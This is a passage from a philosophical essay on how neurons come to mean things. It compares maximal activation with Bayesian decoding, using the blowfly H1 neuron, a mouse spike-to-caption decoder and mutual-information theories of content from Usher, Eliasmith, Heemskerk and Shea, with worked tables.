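The example is a little unfair to maximal activation. An experimenter who had measured the whole tuning curve would name the neuron after its peak, at perhaps 60 degrees, whatever was on the screen. But that label would not give the meaning of a moderate response, which is probably a sign of some other orientation. Decoding gives a content to every response, including weak ones and silence, which is an advantage over giving one content to the whole unit.

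### Reconstructing a stimulus from spikes

Fitzhugh (1958), in *A Statistical Analyzer for Optic Nerve Messages*, modelled the firing of a single optic nerve fibre as a series of spikes separated by random intervals, and assumed that a light stimulus stretches or compresses the series in a characteristic way. He then described a filter that calculates the likelihood of a particular stimulus from the spikes. An analyser built on this filter could detect a flash of known brightness at a known time, work out when a flash of known brightness had occurred, or estimate the brightness of a flash whose time was known.

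In statistics, the likelihood of a stimulus is the forward probability, P(r|s), with the response held fixed. If Fitzhugh meant the word in that sense, his filter still needed base rates to get the backward probability. Eliasmith considers his work an early case of the animal's perspective because Fitzhugh worked out the stimulus only from information the animal would have, and used his own knowledge of the stimulus only to check the answer.

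His suggestion attracted little interest until about 1990. Bialek, Rieke and colleagues then applied the approach to the blowfly's H1 neuron in *Reading a Neural Code* (1991), and a conference paper with the same title describes the method. H1 was a good choice because a fly chasing another can correct its course within about 30 milliseconds, and H1 appears to be an essential link in that process. Since H1 fires at most 100 to 200 times a second, each correction has to depend on a few spikes. The fly also has only a handful of neurons that detect horizontal motion, so it cannot average over many neurons. It cannot obtain a tuning curve either, because that requires averaging over repeated presentations.

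Bialek and colleagues showed a fly a random pattern on an oscilloscope, moved the pattern sideways by a small random step every half a millisecond, and recorded the time of each spike. They then looked for a rule that would turn the spikes into a running estimate of the pattern's velocity. The simplest rule adds up one copy of a fixed curve, F, for each spike:

estimated velocity at time t = Σ_i F(t − t_i)

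Here t_i is the time of the *i*th spike. They chose the F that minimized the squared difference between the estimated and true velocity, then tested it on a part of the recording they had not used to choose it.

This rule worked so well that also accounting for pairs of spikes added almost nothing. An observer could detect a slow back-and-forth movement of 0.01 degrees from one second of spikes, although the fly's photoreceptors are 1.35 degrees apart. For fast movements, the error came close to the limit set by noise in the photoreceptors. Estimates made 10 milliseconds after the motion contained essentially no information. They improved with longer delays up to about 40 milliseconds, close to the fly's reaction time. According to *Real time encoding of motion*, Haag and Borst also recovered velocity from a fly's motion-sensitive neurons in 1997.

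The result describes a pair of neurons, though, because H1's firing rate can rise much further than it can fall. The rate rises when things move from back to front across the eye and falls when they move the other way. A fly has one H1 for each eye and can combine their signals. Bialek and colleagues recorded from only one, so they simulated the other by reversing the motion, then combined the two sets of spikes.

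They also needed the true velocity, which the fly never has, to choose F. The finished decoder uses only spikes, as the fly must, but they could build it only from the observer's perspective.

### Why one curve is straight and the other is not

Four of the researchers who worked on H1, Fred Rieke, David Warland, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and William Bialek, published a book in 1997 called *Spikes*, which compares the two directions for this neuron. The comparison is Eliasmith's main piece of evidence. The experimenters tethered a fly, recorded from H1 for a long time while the velocity varied, and counted how often each velocity occurred together with each number of spikes in a time window. These counts gave them an estimate of the joint probability, P(s,r), from which they calculated both conditional probabilities. They then took the average in each direction:

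average velocity given n spikes = Σ_v v · P(v|n)

average number of spikes given velocity v = Σ_n n · P(n|v)

The average velocity is close to a straight line when plotted against the number of spikes, but the average number of spikes plotted against velocity is a sigmoid, a curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

The ends are flat because motion in one direction can do no more than silence H1, and motion in the other can do no more than drive it to its maximum firing rate. The straight line is more surprising. The highest spike count is compatible with any very fast motion, so the inferred velocity could rise steeply there, depending on how common very fast motion is.

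Suppose a unit fires two spikes when nothing moves. It fires one more for each unit of velocity to the right and one fewer for each unit to the left, but never fewer than zero or more than four. Velocities are whole numbers from −5 to 5.

| Spikes | Velocities that produce them | Average velocity if all are equally common | Average velocity if each extra unit of speed is a tenth as common |
|---|---|---|---|
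| 0 | −5 to −2 | −3.5 | −2.1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The unit's tuning curve is the same in both cases, but its inferred velocities fall close to a straight line only when fast motion is rare. In the reconstruction experiment, the steps came from a roughly normal distribution, in which large values are rare. If the same was true of the data in the book, that would help explain the straight line.

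Eliasmith concludes only that the animal's perspective gives a simpler description, since a linear relation is easier to analyse. He finds it encouraging that representation may be less complicated than it looks from outside. It is hard to derive a claim about content from this simplicity. Both curves come from the same table of counts, and the straight one depends on the stimulus set as well as on the neuron. It would also bend if we measured velocity on a logarithmic scale. And if simplicity determined content, the content of a neuron with a straight tuning curve would be fixed by the relation from stimulus to response, which nobody proposes.

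A better argument from simplicity is that the neurons that receive H1's spikes could plausibly add up a fixed contribution from each spike. The fly could therefore probably use the velocity signal, but this doesn't show that it does.

The straight line also does not show that velocity is the right variable, because the experimenters decoded only velocity. *Features and dimensions* cautions against assuming that velocity is the stimulus for these neurons. They also respond to contrast and size, and a slow, high-contrast pattern can produce as many spikes as a faster, fainter one. In a garden, where all of these vary together, a given number of spikes would be a less reliable sign of velocity than in the laboratory.

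### What counts as the best guess

Eliasmith takes the average velocity as the best estimate for H1, which is standard practice. In the face example, however, he asks which orientation the firing is more likely to indicate, which suggests that the best estimate is the most probable stimulus. A third option is the estimate with the smallest expected error, which depends on how we measure error.

If we measure it by the squared difference between the guess, a, and the true stimulus, the average always wins:

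expected squared error of a = Var(s|r) + (a − E[s|r])²

Here E[s|r] is the average stimulus given the response, and Var(s|r) is the variance of the stimuli around that average. The guess affects only the second term, which is zero when the guess equals the average. If we count every wrong guess as equally bad, the best guess is the most probable stimulus. If we use the absolute difference instead of its square, the best guess is the median, the value with at least half of the probability on or below it and at least half on or above it.

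With a single symmetrical peak, all of these are equal, so the choice among them probably matters little for H1, but it matters a great deal when there are two peaks. Suppose a neuron fires to faces turned far to the left or right. After a particular response, the face is at −60 degrees (to the left) with probability 0.4, at 40 degrees with probability 0.3, and at 60 degrees with probability 0.3.

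| Guess | Chance of being exactly right | Average error (degrees) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60° (most probable) | 0.4 | 66 | 7,320 |
| 40° (median) | 0.3 | 46 | 4,120 |
| 6° (average) | 0 | 52.8 | 2,964 |

Each guess is the best by one standard. The average is almost straight ahead, but the face is never at that orientation when the neuron responds in this way, so it would be strange to call the average the content. The most probable orientation has a problem too, because it is to the left, while the probability that the face is turned to the right is 0.6. A monkey that only needed to know which way the face was turned should guess that it was turned to the right, and one that needed the exact orientation should guess −60 degrees.

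So "what can best be inferred" has no definite meaning until we specify the possible answers and how bad each mistake would be. We cannot get either from the recording. We could base them on the animal's needs, in line with Godfrey-Smith's point about missed prey and dangerous predators, but the content would then depend on more than the probabilities. Or we could say that the response means the whole distribution, with no single best guess. It would then be unclear what would make a response mistaken, since a face at any of the three orientations would fit it.

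### Nizami's objection

In *I, NEURON*, Nizami (2017) argues that talk of decoding treats neurons as little people. After reviewing more than 90 papers on sensory neurons, Nizami concludes that neuroscientists routinely describe neurons as observers that recognise, decide and guess. A prominent example is a 1991 paper by Bialek and colleagues, which describes an organism as observing the activity of its own neurons in real time. But the laboratory staff, not the organism, observed the spikes, chose the filter and did the calculations. Nizami suggests replacing the word "neurons" in such papers with "graduate students or postdocs" to make clear who is doing the work.

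Nizami also sees no evidence that the brain decodes anything, or any reason why it should. An experimenter's decoder picks an item from a list, such as "green Granny Smith apple", which is different from the experience of seeing an apple. If the brain has already produced that experience, it has nothing left to reconstruct. Nizami thinks that neuroscientists' information measurements are meaningless because they compare stimuli with spike counts, whereas in Claude Shannon's original theory the symbols sent and received come from the same alphabet. This argument is weak, because mutual information requires only that two variables have a joint probability distribution, even if they do not share an alphabet.

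The best reply to the main objection is to accept that the laboratory does the decoding. Nizami quotes Rufin van Rullen and Simon Thorpe, who describe their reconstruction of an image as a test of what a code could support and deny that the visual system's job is to reconstruct images. An experimenter can run such a test without assuming that the animal does the same decoding. Eliasmith likewise grants that nobody can literally take the animal's perspective, but an experimenter can use only the information that passes through the animal.

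That still does not explain how an animal could come to act on its spikes as a good decoder would, when it has never been able to compare them with the true stimulus. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing *Spikes* in The Bactra Review, plausibly suggests natural selection. It acts on animals in environments where stimuli have real base rates, so it could shape both how neurons respond and how later neurons react to them, until frogs treat small moving black dots as edible bugs. This would not require any neuron to calculate anything. Shalizi criticises the book for repeatedly claiming that neurons must use Bayes' rule, since a cell has no access to the forward probability and so could not apply the rule.

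Eliasmith holds that animals start life with a rough statistical model of the world, and cites evidence that three-month-old infants already perceive objects as unified. That evidence somewhat supports the idea that evolution supplies part of the decoder, although perceiving whole objects is very different from decoding one neuron's spikes.

The reply avoids assuming little people inside the brain, but it also weakens the view. A benchmark measures what someone could infer from a response, but supporters of decoding wanted to know what the response means to the animal. To infer the second from the first, they need evidence that the animal uses what the experimenter can decode.

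### A decoder that writes sentences

Modern decoders can output much more than a velocity. The one in *Can neurons speak?* (Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) uses the spikes of a mouse's neurons to describe in English what the mouse is looking at. Lad and colleagues' method also produces a description in words, but it describes a neuron's preference, using the pictures that drive that neuron.

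The researchers used recordings from 16 sessions in which mice watched film clips and photographs. They trained a network to take about a sixth of a second of spikes and predict CLIP's representation of what was on the screen. CLIP is an artificial network that represents images and captions in a common format. A language model, LLaVA, which had not been trained on neural data, then turned the prediction into a sentence.

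They scored each sentence by how similar its meaning was to that of a caption another model had written from the actual picture. A score near 1 means the two have the same meaning, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

| Test | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 200 frames from the middle of a 900-frame film, left out of training | 0.367 | 0.020 (unrelated text) |
| The last 700 frames, after training on the first 200 | 0.170 | 0.062 (unrelated text) |
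| 18 photographs left out of training | 0.282 | 0.222 (captions of the wrong photographs) |

The last row is the hardest comparison, because captions of photographs resemble one another more than they resemble unrelated text. The decoder beat chance there by only 0.06. It described an unseen photograph of a tiger in long grass as "a tiger walking through the grass" and an elk as a black bird in flight. LLaVA writes a fluent sentence in both cases, so fluency is not evidence that the spikes contained the information.

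The paper's subtitle refers to narration "at single-cell resolution", and the recordings do separate individual neurons. But Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that the decoder needed about 30 neurons from the primary visual cortex, or 50 to 100 from higher visual areas, to beat a random caption, which scores about 0.28 on the film. With about ten neurons, its sentences were close to random, while the largest groups reached about 0.45. The score of 0.170 in the second row is also below that of a random caption, although above that of unrelated text.

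The researchers also compared three types of inhibitory neuron, pooling cells of each type from several mice. For the same frame of a parked car, the decoder described the car when it used either of two types and a dark room with a single light when it used the third. They tentatively suggest that the third type may be linked to lighting and contrast. That group was the smallest, with 33 neurons against 49 and 73, so its descriptions may be vaguer only because the decoder had fewer neurons to use.

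These results are impressive for groups of neurons, but they do not help much in determining what one neuron means. If a unit means what can best be inferred from its activity alone, most units in the mouse's visual cortex probably mean something much vaguer than a parked car.

### Why the view needs both probabilities

After arguing for the animal's perspective, Eliasmith admits that he deliberately overstated the contrast. Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities, and he does not recommend that neuroscientists abandon their usual method.

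He also denies that the forward probability is easier to measure in any way that matters, because a full account of how a neuron relates to its environment requires a good estimate of the natural base rates, whichever probability the experimenter starts from. The backward probability looks harder to obtain because an experimenter cannot force a neuron to respond and then see which stimulus caused it.

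Nobody can measure either probability completely, because there are too many possible stimuli and too few trials. Eliasmith therefore recommends estimating the joint probability in as many ways as possible and checking whether the estimates agree. Researchers have studied H1 in both directions. Besides reconstructing velocity from spikes, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek measured how reliably the neuron responds to brief stimuli and how well its responses distinguish similar ones, in *Statistical Reliability of a Blowfly Movement-Sensitive Neuron*.

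Agreement of this kind would make the numbers more trustworthy. But two researchers could agree on every number for the unit with one rare and one common stimulus and still disagree about whether it stands for A or B. Eliasmith's own proposal about content, the statistical dependence hypothesis, therefore starts from the joint probability and gives neither direction priority.

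## Theories that combine both directions

Several theories of content build on mutual information, which is the same in both directions and so seems to avoid a choice between the forward and backward probabilities. These theories still differ, mainly in whether they compare single stimuli, using pointwise mutual information, or whole variables, using the average.

### Usher's two comparisons

Usher's summary in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, sounds like decoding. The conditions behind it are different. Artiga and Sebastián write them like this, for a unit R_i and a stimulus S_i:

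1. P(R_i|S_i) > P(R_i|S_j) for every other stimulus S_j
2. P(S_i|R_i) > P(S_i|R_j) for every other unit R_j

Here R_i means that the unit is active, and the unit represents the stimulus S_i if and only if both conditions hold. Condition 1 is that S_i makes the unit more likely to respond than any other stimulus does. Condition 2 is that the unit's activity makes S_i more probable than any other unit's activity does.

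For a unit that is either on or off, the comparison of stimuli is the same as maximal activation. A decoder normally compares how probable different stimuli are once the unit has responded. Neither condition does this, although the comparison of units does use a backward probability.

Artiga and Sebastián's example has two groups of neurons: DOG, which responds mainly to dogs, and MAMMAL, which responds to mammals of all kinds. Suppose each group is a single unit and an animal meets 1,000 things.

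| Unit | Fires to dogs (100) | Fires to other mammals (400) | Fires to everything else (500) | Share of its firings that come from dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOG | 90 (90%) | 20 (5%) | 10 (2%) | 75% |
| MAMMAL | 95 (95%) | 360 (90%) | 5 (1%) | 21% |

Dogs activate both DOG and MAMMAL more than any other stimulus does, so comparing stimuli cannot distinguish the two units. When we compare the units instead, the chance that a dog is present is 75% if DOG fires and only 21% if MAMMAL fires, so only DOG represents dogs.

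Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, stresses that we must condition on the stimulus when comparing stimuli and on the unit when comparing units. If we conditioned on the stimulus to compare the units in the table, MAMMAL would be chosen over DOG, because it fires to 95% of dogs and DOG to only 90%. MAMMAL has the higher rate simply because it fires to so many things.

Usher's example of conditioning on the stimulus is a vulnerable animal that raises many false alarms. Suppose it hears 1,000 rustles, 10 from predators and 990 from the wind, and its "danger" unit fires for nine of the predators and 198 of the gusts. The wind causes 96% of the 207 firings, so conditioning on the unit would make "danger" mean wind. Conditioning on the stimulus makes it mean predators, because the unit fires for 90% of predators and 20% of gusts, even though most of its firings are false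 alarms.

*Information and Metacognition*, by Sebastián and Artiga, sets out the full inequalities, which show that the rule follows from arithmetic. To rank two stimuli for one unit by pointwise mutual information, we compare P(R|S_i)/P(R) with P(R|S_j)/P(R). The denominators are the same, so we can drop them. In the backward form, we compare P(S_i|R)/P(S_i) with P(S_j|R)/P(S_j). Those denominators are two different base rates, and dropping them can change the order, which is why the wind ranked first.

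Usher's theory amounts to the rule that a unit represents a stimulus when their pointwise mutual information is higher than the unit has with any other stimulus and higher than the stimulus has with any other unit. The unit DOG represents dogs because their value, 2.91 bits, meets both conditions. The unit MAMMAL has 1.05 bits with dogs and 0.97 with other mammals, so its best stimulus is dogs, but it represents nothing because dogs have a higher value with DOG.

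Adding "mammals" to the list of candidates does not help. MAMMAL fires in response to 91% of mammals, which is a weighted average of 95% for dogs and 90% for the rest. Since an average is never higher than the highest number in it, a broad category can never have a higher rate than its most effective subcategory. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds would not help either, because dogs are as natural a kind as mammals.

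Usher also writes that when a cell fires, the kind it represents is the one most likely to be present. The danger example shows that this does not follow from his conditions. It would follow if every stimulus were equally common, and he does say that researchers in practice measure in a neutral context, assuming that contexts favouring different stimuli balance out. That is reasonable in an experiment, but outside one an animal encounters some stimuli more often than others.

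Another consequence is that what a unit represents depends only on how it responds now, not on how it came to respond that way. Usher cites an experiment in which Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs, and then changed the task. By his account, some neurons in the prefrontal cortex that had responded to cats came to respond to animals with long legs. Usher concludes that these neurons now represent animals with long legs. If content depended on the monkeys' history, he argues, the neurons should probably still represent cats.

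The greatest surprise reduction theory, published in 2020, keeps only the comparison of stimuli. It defines a signal's content as the event whose probability the signal raises by the largest factor. If we measure the increase from the event's base rate, this is equivalent to Usher's condition 1 by Bayes' rule. The theory instead uses a baseline averaged over all the signals in use, which can rank events differently. Under this theory, a signal can mean "danger" even if it is usually wrong, and two units can have the same content because the theory doesn't compare units.

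The theory avoids the disjunction problem because the factor for "horse or cow" always lies between the factors for horses and for cows, so the pair never has the highest factor. The drawback is that the same arithmetic excludes "mammal", so MAMMAL now means "dog", just as DOG does.

### Dependence under all conditions

Eliasmith compares variables instead of single stimuli. His statistical dependence hypothesis says that the causes that matter for a neuron's content are the set that has the highest statistical dependence with its responses "under all stimulus conditions". The hypothesis covers the neuron's whole pattern of responses, weak and strong, rather than a single burst of spikes. Eliasmith treats mutual information as the natural measure of dependence, which for a whole pattern means average mutual information.

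The average gives MAMMAL a content. These are the figures, in bits, for the same 1,000 encounters:

| Variable | Information shared with DOG | Information shared with MAMMAL |
|---|---|---|
| Dog or not | 0.293 | 0.090 |
| Mammal or not | 0.079 | 0.737 |
| Dog, other mammal, or neither | 0.297 | 0.739 |

As expected, MAMMAL shares about eight times as much information with "mammal or not" as with "dog or not". But the bottom row is slightly higher still for both units. A more detailed variable always shares at least as much information with a unit as a coarser one does, because it determines the coarser one. So if every variable is a candidate, none can share more information with a unit than a complete description of whatever is in front of the animal.

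One could choose the coarsest variable that keeps nearly all of the information. "Dog or not" would pass, since it keeps over 98% of the information that DOG shares with the three-way variable. But this rule needs a threshold for "nearly all", and comparing probabilities was meant to avoid such arbitrary thresholds.

The hypothesis first appeared in Eliasmith's dissertation. *Neurosemantics and Categories* (Eliasmith, 2005) restricts the candidates in two ways. They must cause the neuron's activity, meaning that energy passes from them to the neuron. This excludes coincidences, such as the clock on the Peace Tower in Ottawa striking twelve whenever Eliasmith goes to lunch in Montreal. They must also lie outside the nervous system, since a neuron probably depends most on the neurons that send it input. Neither restriction prevents the hypothesis from selecting the more detailed variable.

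In this chapter, the hypothesis determines only what a neuron refers to. The properties the neuron ascribes to that thing depend on the decoder that best recovers the stimulus from the activity across all conditions. The theory therefore uses decoding, but only after the dependence has determined what there is to decode.

Eliasmith uses "all stimulus conditions" to mean every variation in the physical variables that connect the thing to the neuron, such as distance and lighting. He admits that nobody can test them all, since there are no animals halfway between a dog and a cat. Mutual information is an average that depends on how often each condition occurs, but we cannot tell from "all stimulus conditions" whether to weight the conditions equally or by how often the animal encounters them.

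To explain error, Eliasmith has a separate rule that a response on a single occasion refers to the cause it depends on most under the conditions at that moment. Over all conditions, the firing of the blowfly's H1 neuron depends most on horizontal velocity. Suppose we flash a row of lights in quick succession, so that they appear to move, and H1 fires. Its response refers to the flashes, but it still means that something is moving at a certain velocity. Nothing is moving, so the neuron has misrepresented the flashes.

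The example depends on treating flashes and velocities as different causes. If well-timed flashes drive H1 just as real movement does, its firing should depend more on "movement, or flashes timed to look like movement" than on movement alone, and its response to flashes would not be an error. Eliasmith recognises that he needs a reason to separate the two causes.

Eliasmith does answer a similar objection in the 2005 chapter, about a "dog" unit that once fires in response to a cat. He argues that, under all conditions, that cat has its highest dependence with a "cat" unit, so it cannot be part of what "dog" refers to. Usher compares units in the same way. A critic might propose that the "dog" unit refers instead to "dogs, or this cat under these conditions." Eliasmith replies that one cannot test a cat-under-these-conditions under all conditions, because the description already rules most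 of them out.

The reply is harder to apply to H1. The timing of the flashes could be part of the stimulus or one of the conditions, and if it is part of the stimulus, the disjunction remains. The reply also requires that some other unit track such flashes better than H1 does.

Eliasmith prefers to call representations better or worse, rather than right or wrong, because every representation fails if we ask for enough precision. Someone who has just seen a black dog, for example, will eventually pick the wrong swatch if asked to match its color among increasingly similar shades of black. This argument is convincing for shades of black, but less convincing for cases like H1's, where the neuron signals movement when nothing is moving.

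### Maximal mutual information

Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, defends a theory called maxMI, which limits the candidates further. A unit's content is the external variable with which it shares the most mutual information, subject to three restrictions:

- The unit's responses count as different only if later parts of the brain can use the difference.
- The values of the external variable have to be ones that the animal's senses can tell apart.
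- The candidates have to be relevant to the function of the system that contains the unit.

Heemskerk takes this notion of function from the philosopher Robert Cummins. A part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole, such as recognising faces, regardless of how the part evolved.

Heemskerk illustrates the theory with an imaginary neuron that enables people to recognise faces. It is on 10% of the time, and its content could be eye separation, ear separation or mouth width. With invented probabilities, the neuron shares 1.147 bits with eye separation, 0.230 with ear separation and 0.451 with mouth width, so it represents eye separation.

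The largest of these figures is impossible, because a unit that is on a tenth of the time can carry at most 0.469 bits of information. The error seems to come from the invented probabilities. One eye separation has a base rate of 0.22 and turns the neuron on with probability 0.545, so this separation alone would turn it on 12% of the time, which is already more than a tenth. The error does not affect the theory, but it obscures how little information one on-off neuron could give about six possible eye separations.

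The restriction to a function might stop us from having to choose the most detailed variable as what a unit represents. If the system's function is to recognise dogs, we could leave "dog, other mammal, or neither" off the list of candidates, and DOG would represent "dog or not". But we would have to know that the function was to recognise dogs and not to sort animals into kinds, and we would then already have more or less decided what DOG represents. Heemskerk accepts that appealing to functions leaves some of this indeterminacy unresolved.

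Heemskerk also wants the content to be a variable whose values all make a difference to the system, and suggests finding it by repeatedly switching to variables about which less uncertainty remains once we know the response, on the grounds that this increases the mutual information. That is true if the variables are equally uncertain to begin with, but a coarser variable starts with less uncertainty, so switching to it can reduce both the remaining uncertainty and the mutual information. Once we know whether DOG has fired, 1.06 bits of uncertainty remain about the three-way variable and only 0.18 about "dog or not", yet DOG shares more information with the three-way variable.

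### Whether neuroscientists already assume it

Heemskerk's main argument for maxMI is that neuroscientists rely on it without saying so. As evidence, Heemskerk cites three methods for finding out what a neuron represents.

In *spike-triggered averaging*, experimenters present many stimuli, often random patterns of black and white, and average the ones that made a neuron fire. Heemskerk compares this to a study in which Schyns and colleagues told people, falsely, that some images of random noise contained hidden faces. The average of the images in which people reported a face looks like a face. If the stimuli follow a normal distribution and some mild conditions hold, the spike-triggered average also maximises mutual information. Otherwise, researchers treat any difference between the average and the most informative pattern as a bias to correct, and a standard review recommends a method that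 measures the information directly.

The method of *maximally informative dimensions* looks for the features of a stimulus that a neuron responds to. When a neuron fires to a picture of a house, it could be responding to the colour, the square windows, or the lines along the edges. Researchers describe each picture with a long list of numbers, then search for the few combinations of those numbers that explicitly maximise the information shared with the neuron's response.

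*Conditional mutual information* is the information that two variables share once we already know a third. Suppose that once we know the variable Z, no other candidate Y tells us anything more about the response R. Then no candidate can share more information with R than Z does:

I(R;Y) ≤ I(R;Y,Z) = I(R;Z) + I(R;Y|Z) = I(R;Z)

Heemskerk is right about the mathematics of this case, but that doesn't show that the researchers hold the theory. All three methods choose among features of stimuli that an experimenter has already picked, and a scientist can use mutual information to find the feature that best predicts a neuron's firing without believing that the neuron means that feature. Heemskerk quotes the neuroscientist Liam Paninski, who describes the question behind spike-triggered averaging as what makes a given neuron fire, which is the question maximal activation answers. For a neuron that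 simply adds up its inputs, the spike-triggered average of random noise patterns also shows which pattern of a given contrast would drive it hardest, so someone who believed in maximal activation would use the same method.

Heemskerk proposes testing theories of content by working out how scientists would behave if they held each one. This is a good standard, but Heemskerk uses it to compare maxMI with a much weaker theory, on which any correlation is enough for content. Heemskerk points out that researchers look for the stimulus that produces the strongest response, rather than settling for any activity. This is evidence against the weaker theory, but it supports maximal activation at least as well as it supports maxMI.

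Conditional mutual information is also less helpful when no single variable accounts for the response. Researchers can then combine several variables into a new one, which always shares at least as much information with the response as any of its parts, so the method tends to select more detailed variables. Heemskerk's example is a study in which Liu and colleagues found that a furrowed brow conveys both disgust and its intensity. As Heemskerk notes, that study concerns faces representing emotions, so it is not direct evidence about what neuroscientists think neurons mean.

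The argument shows that researchers often want the strongest dependence they can find. Heemskerk allows that much of the talk of content in neuroscience may be only a gloss that makes the results easier to follow, and does not claim that maxMI applies to all of it.

### Shea's case for a weaker correlation

The weak theory belongs to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who has reasons for wanting so little. On Shea's definition, a state F of an animal carries information about a condition G in the world if it changes the probability of G at all:

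P(G|F) ≠ P(G)

Most states carry information about many things in this sense. A state's content is whichever of these most directly explains how the animal's behaviour succeeded and why evolution or learning preserved it. If a state is loosely correlated with predators and makes the animal run, it represents predators, because running from predators kept the animal's ancestors alive.

The neuroscientist Randy Gallistel urged Shea to use mutual information instead, as a clearer and more useful measure. Heemskerk finds three reasons in Shea's work for declining:

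- The condition that explains an animal's success may not be the one with which its state shares the most information, which could be something much closer to its senses.
- Learning needs correlations that the brain could exploit but does not exploit yet, and a demand for the strongest one would leave fewer of them.
- Mutual information belongs to a different project, which is to explain why the brain has its particular wiring. One well-known theory of that kind, infomax, holds that sensory systems adjust themselves so that their parts share as much information as possible.

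Heemskerk's answer to the last point is convincing. How closely two things are related now is a different question from how a system could make them more closely related, and mutual information can help answer both. On learning, Heemskerk replies that maxMI also covers information that is available to the system but not yet used. On explaining success, Heemskerk suggests that Shea wants to know why an animal has a certain state, whereas neuroscientists want to know how the state produces behaviour.

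That last division of labour is too neat for the "danger" unit, which shares only 0.016 bits with the presence of a predator. If loud rustles activate the unit much more often than soft ones, it could easily share more information with loudness. But predators are the reason running away is worth the effort, so Shea's theory still gives the natural answer, that the unit represents predators. Correlation contributes very little to that answer. Almost everything around an animal is correlated with its states to some extent, so the unit's content depends almost entirely on what explains the animal's behaviour.

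### Two units with one content, and one unit with two

Brains often use several units to represent the same thing, and Artiga and Sebastián object that Usher's theory rules this out because it compares units. Their example is an object that an animal can both see and hear. According to the intersensory redundancy hypothesis, matching sights and sounds both specify the object's path, which helps an infant perceive that the object keeps moving when it passes behind a screen. One network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex would then both represent the path. But if the path has a probability of 0.90 given activity in the visual network and 0.85 given activity in the auditory one, then on Usher's theory only the visual network represents it.

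Artiga and Sebastián claim only that experiments, rather than a definition of content, should decide whether the hypothesis about infants is true. A stranger consequence is that damage to one unit can change what another means. If the animal in the earlier table lost DOG, no remaining unit would beat MAMMAL, so MAMMAL would represent dogs even though its own responses had not changed.

Usher intended his conditions for simple concepts, where one concept for each kind of thing may be a fair idealisation. The same idealisation is poor for single neurons, because many of them have nearly the same preferred stimulus. Theories that compare only stimuli, such as maxMI and greatest surprise reduction, avoid this problem. Eliasmith cannot easily drop the comparison of units, because he needs it to exclude the cat from the meaning of "dog".

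The opposite objection concerns colours. The human eye has only three types of cone cell, so two surfaces that reflect different mixtures of wavelengths can affect it in exactly the same way, and their colours are then called *metamers*. Suppose a network in the visual cortex responds to two metamers, C1 and C2, but is very slightly more likely to respond to C1, perhaps because the surfaces match in daylight but not quite under a lamp. Intuitively, the network represents "C1 or C2", but Usher's theory implies that it represents only C1, even if C2 is nearly as common.

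One remedy is to allow ties. Rupert allows rough ties between natural kinds, and Artiga and Sebastián consider extending this to both of Usher's conditions by changing "greater than" to "at least as great as". This change would solve the colour case if the difference were small enough to ignore. It would also solve the auditory network case at 0.85, but not at 0.60, and the senses are often as unequal as in the 0.60 case.

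Allowing rough ties causes a different problem for MAMMAL. Its 90% for other mammals is now close enough to its 95% for dogs that both pass the comparison of stimuli. But DOG still scores higher than MAMMAL for dogs in the comparison of units, 75% to 21%, so of the three kinds of thing in the table, MAMMAL represents only mammals other than dogs.

Heemskerk's remedy is the "content profile", in which a unit represents every variable that ties for the most mutual information with it. This rule is no more generous than Rupert's, but maxMI depends on it less, because mutual information is an average and can be higher for a disjunction than for either of its parts. Suppose C1 and C2 each make up 10% of the surfaces an animal sees, and the network responds to 90% of C1, 88% of C2 and 5% of everything else. Its response shares 0.18 bits with whether a surface is C1, and 0.43 bits with whether it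 is either C1 or C2. The metamer objection is therefore a much stronger objection to Usher's theory than to maxMI.

Artiga and Sebastián point out that a tie cannot distinguish a unit that stands for two things from a unit that stands for one and regularly responds to the other by mistake. The average cannot distinguish them either. If a predator's state responds to bees and droneflies as the network responds to C1 and C2, the state shares the most information with "either a bee or a dronefly, or neither", so avoiding a dronefly does not count as a mistake, just as it does not on Rupert's theory.

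## When the two methods agree: the frequency and range of stimuli

Bees and droneflies are a hard case because they trigger the predator's state equally often. Most pairs of stimuli are less evenly matched, and for those pairs maximal activation and decoding often give the same answer. Bayes' rule gives the exact conditions under which the two methods agree.

Take one response, r, and two stimuli, s₁ and s₂. Whichever stimulus we consider, P(r) is the same, so it drops out of the comparison and a decoder ranks the stimuli by P(r|s)P(s). It prefers s₁ if

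P(r|s₁) / P(r|s₂) > P(s₂) / P(s₁)

The left side is how many times more likely s₁ is than s₂ to produce the response, and the right side is how many times more common s₂ is than s₁. With equal base rates, the right side is 1, so the decoder ranks stimuli by their forward probability. With unequal base rates, the decoder still chooses the stimulus with the highest forward probability if no other stimulus is common enough to offset that advantage.

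For the unit with one rare and one common stimulus, A is nine times more likely than B to make the unit fire, but B is 19 times more common, so the decoder picks B. Here is the same unit with other base rates:

| Base rate of A | Probability of A once the unit has fired | Decoder's guess | Pointwise mutual information of A with firing | Pointwise mutual information of B with firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
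| 0.05 | 0.32 | B | +2.68 bits | −0.49 bits |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | tie | +2.32 bits | −0.85 bits |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | A | +1.79 bits | −1.38 bits |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | A | +0.85 bits | −2.32 bits |

The two methods agree when A makes up more than a tenth of the stimuli. With equal base rates, 450 of every 500 firings come from A, and when the unit is silent, the stimulus is B with a probability of 0.90. The best guess now depends on whether the unit fires, whereas before, B was so common that it was always the best guess. Although the unit hasn't changed, the mutual information between it and the stimulus rises from 0.12 to 0.53 bits.

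A has the higher pointwise mutual information in every row. Base rates change these values but never their order, as the comparison of stimuli in Usher's theory showed. A decoder that selects the stimulus with the largest proportional rise in probability therefore always selects the one with the highest forward probability. Only a decoder that selects the most probable stimulus can give a different result.

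The condition applies to one response at a time, which matters for neurons that respond by degrees. Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes on average to its preferred stimulus and 10 to a rival, and that its spikes follow the Poisson model. The ratio of the forward probabilities for n spikes is then

P(n | preferred) / P(n | rival) = 2ⁿ · e⁻¹⁰

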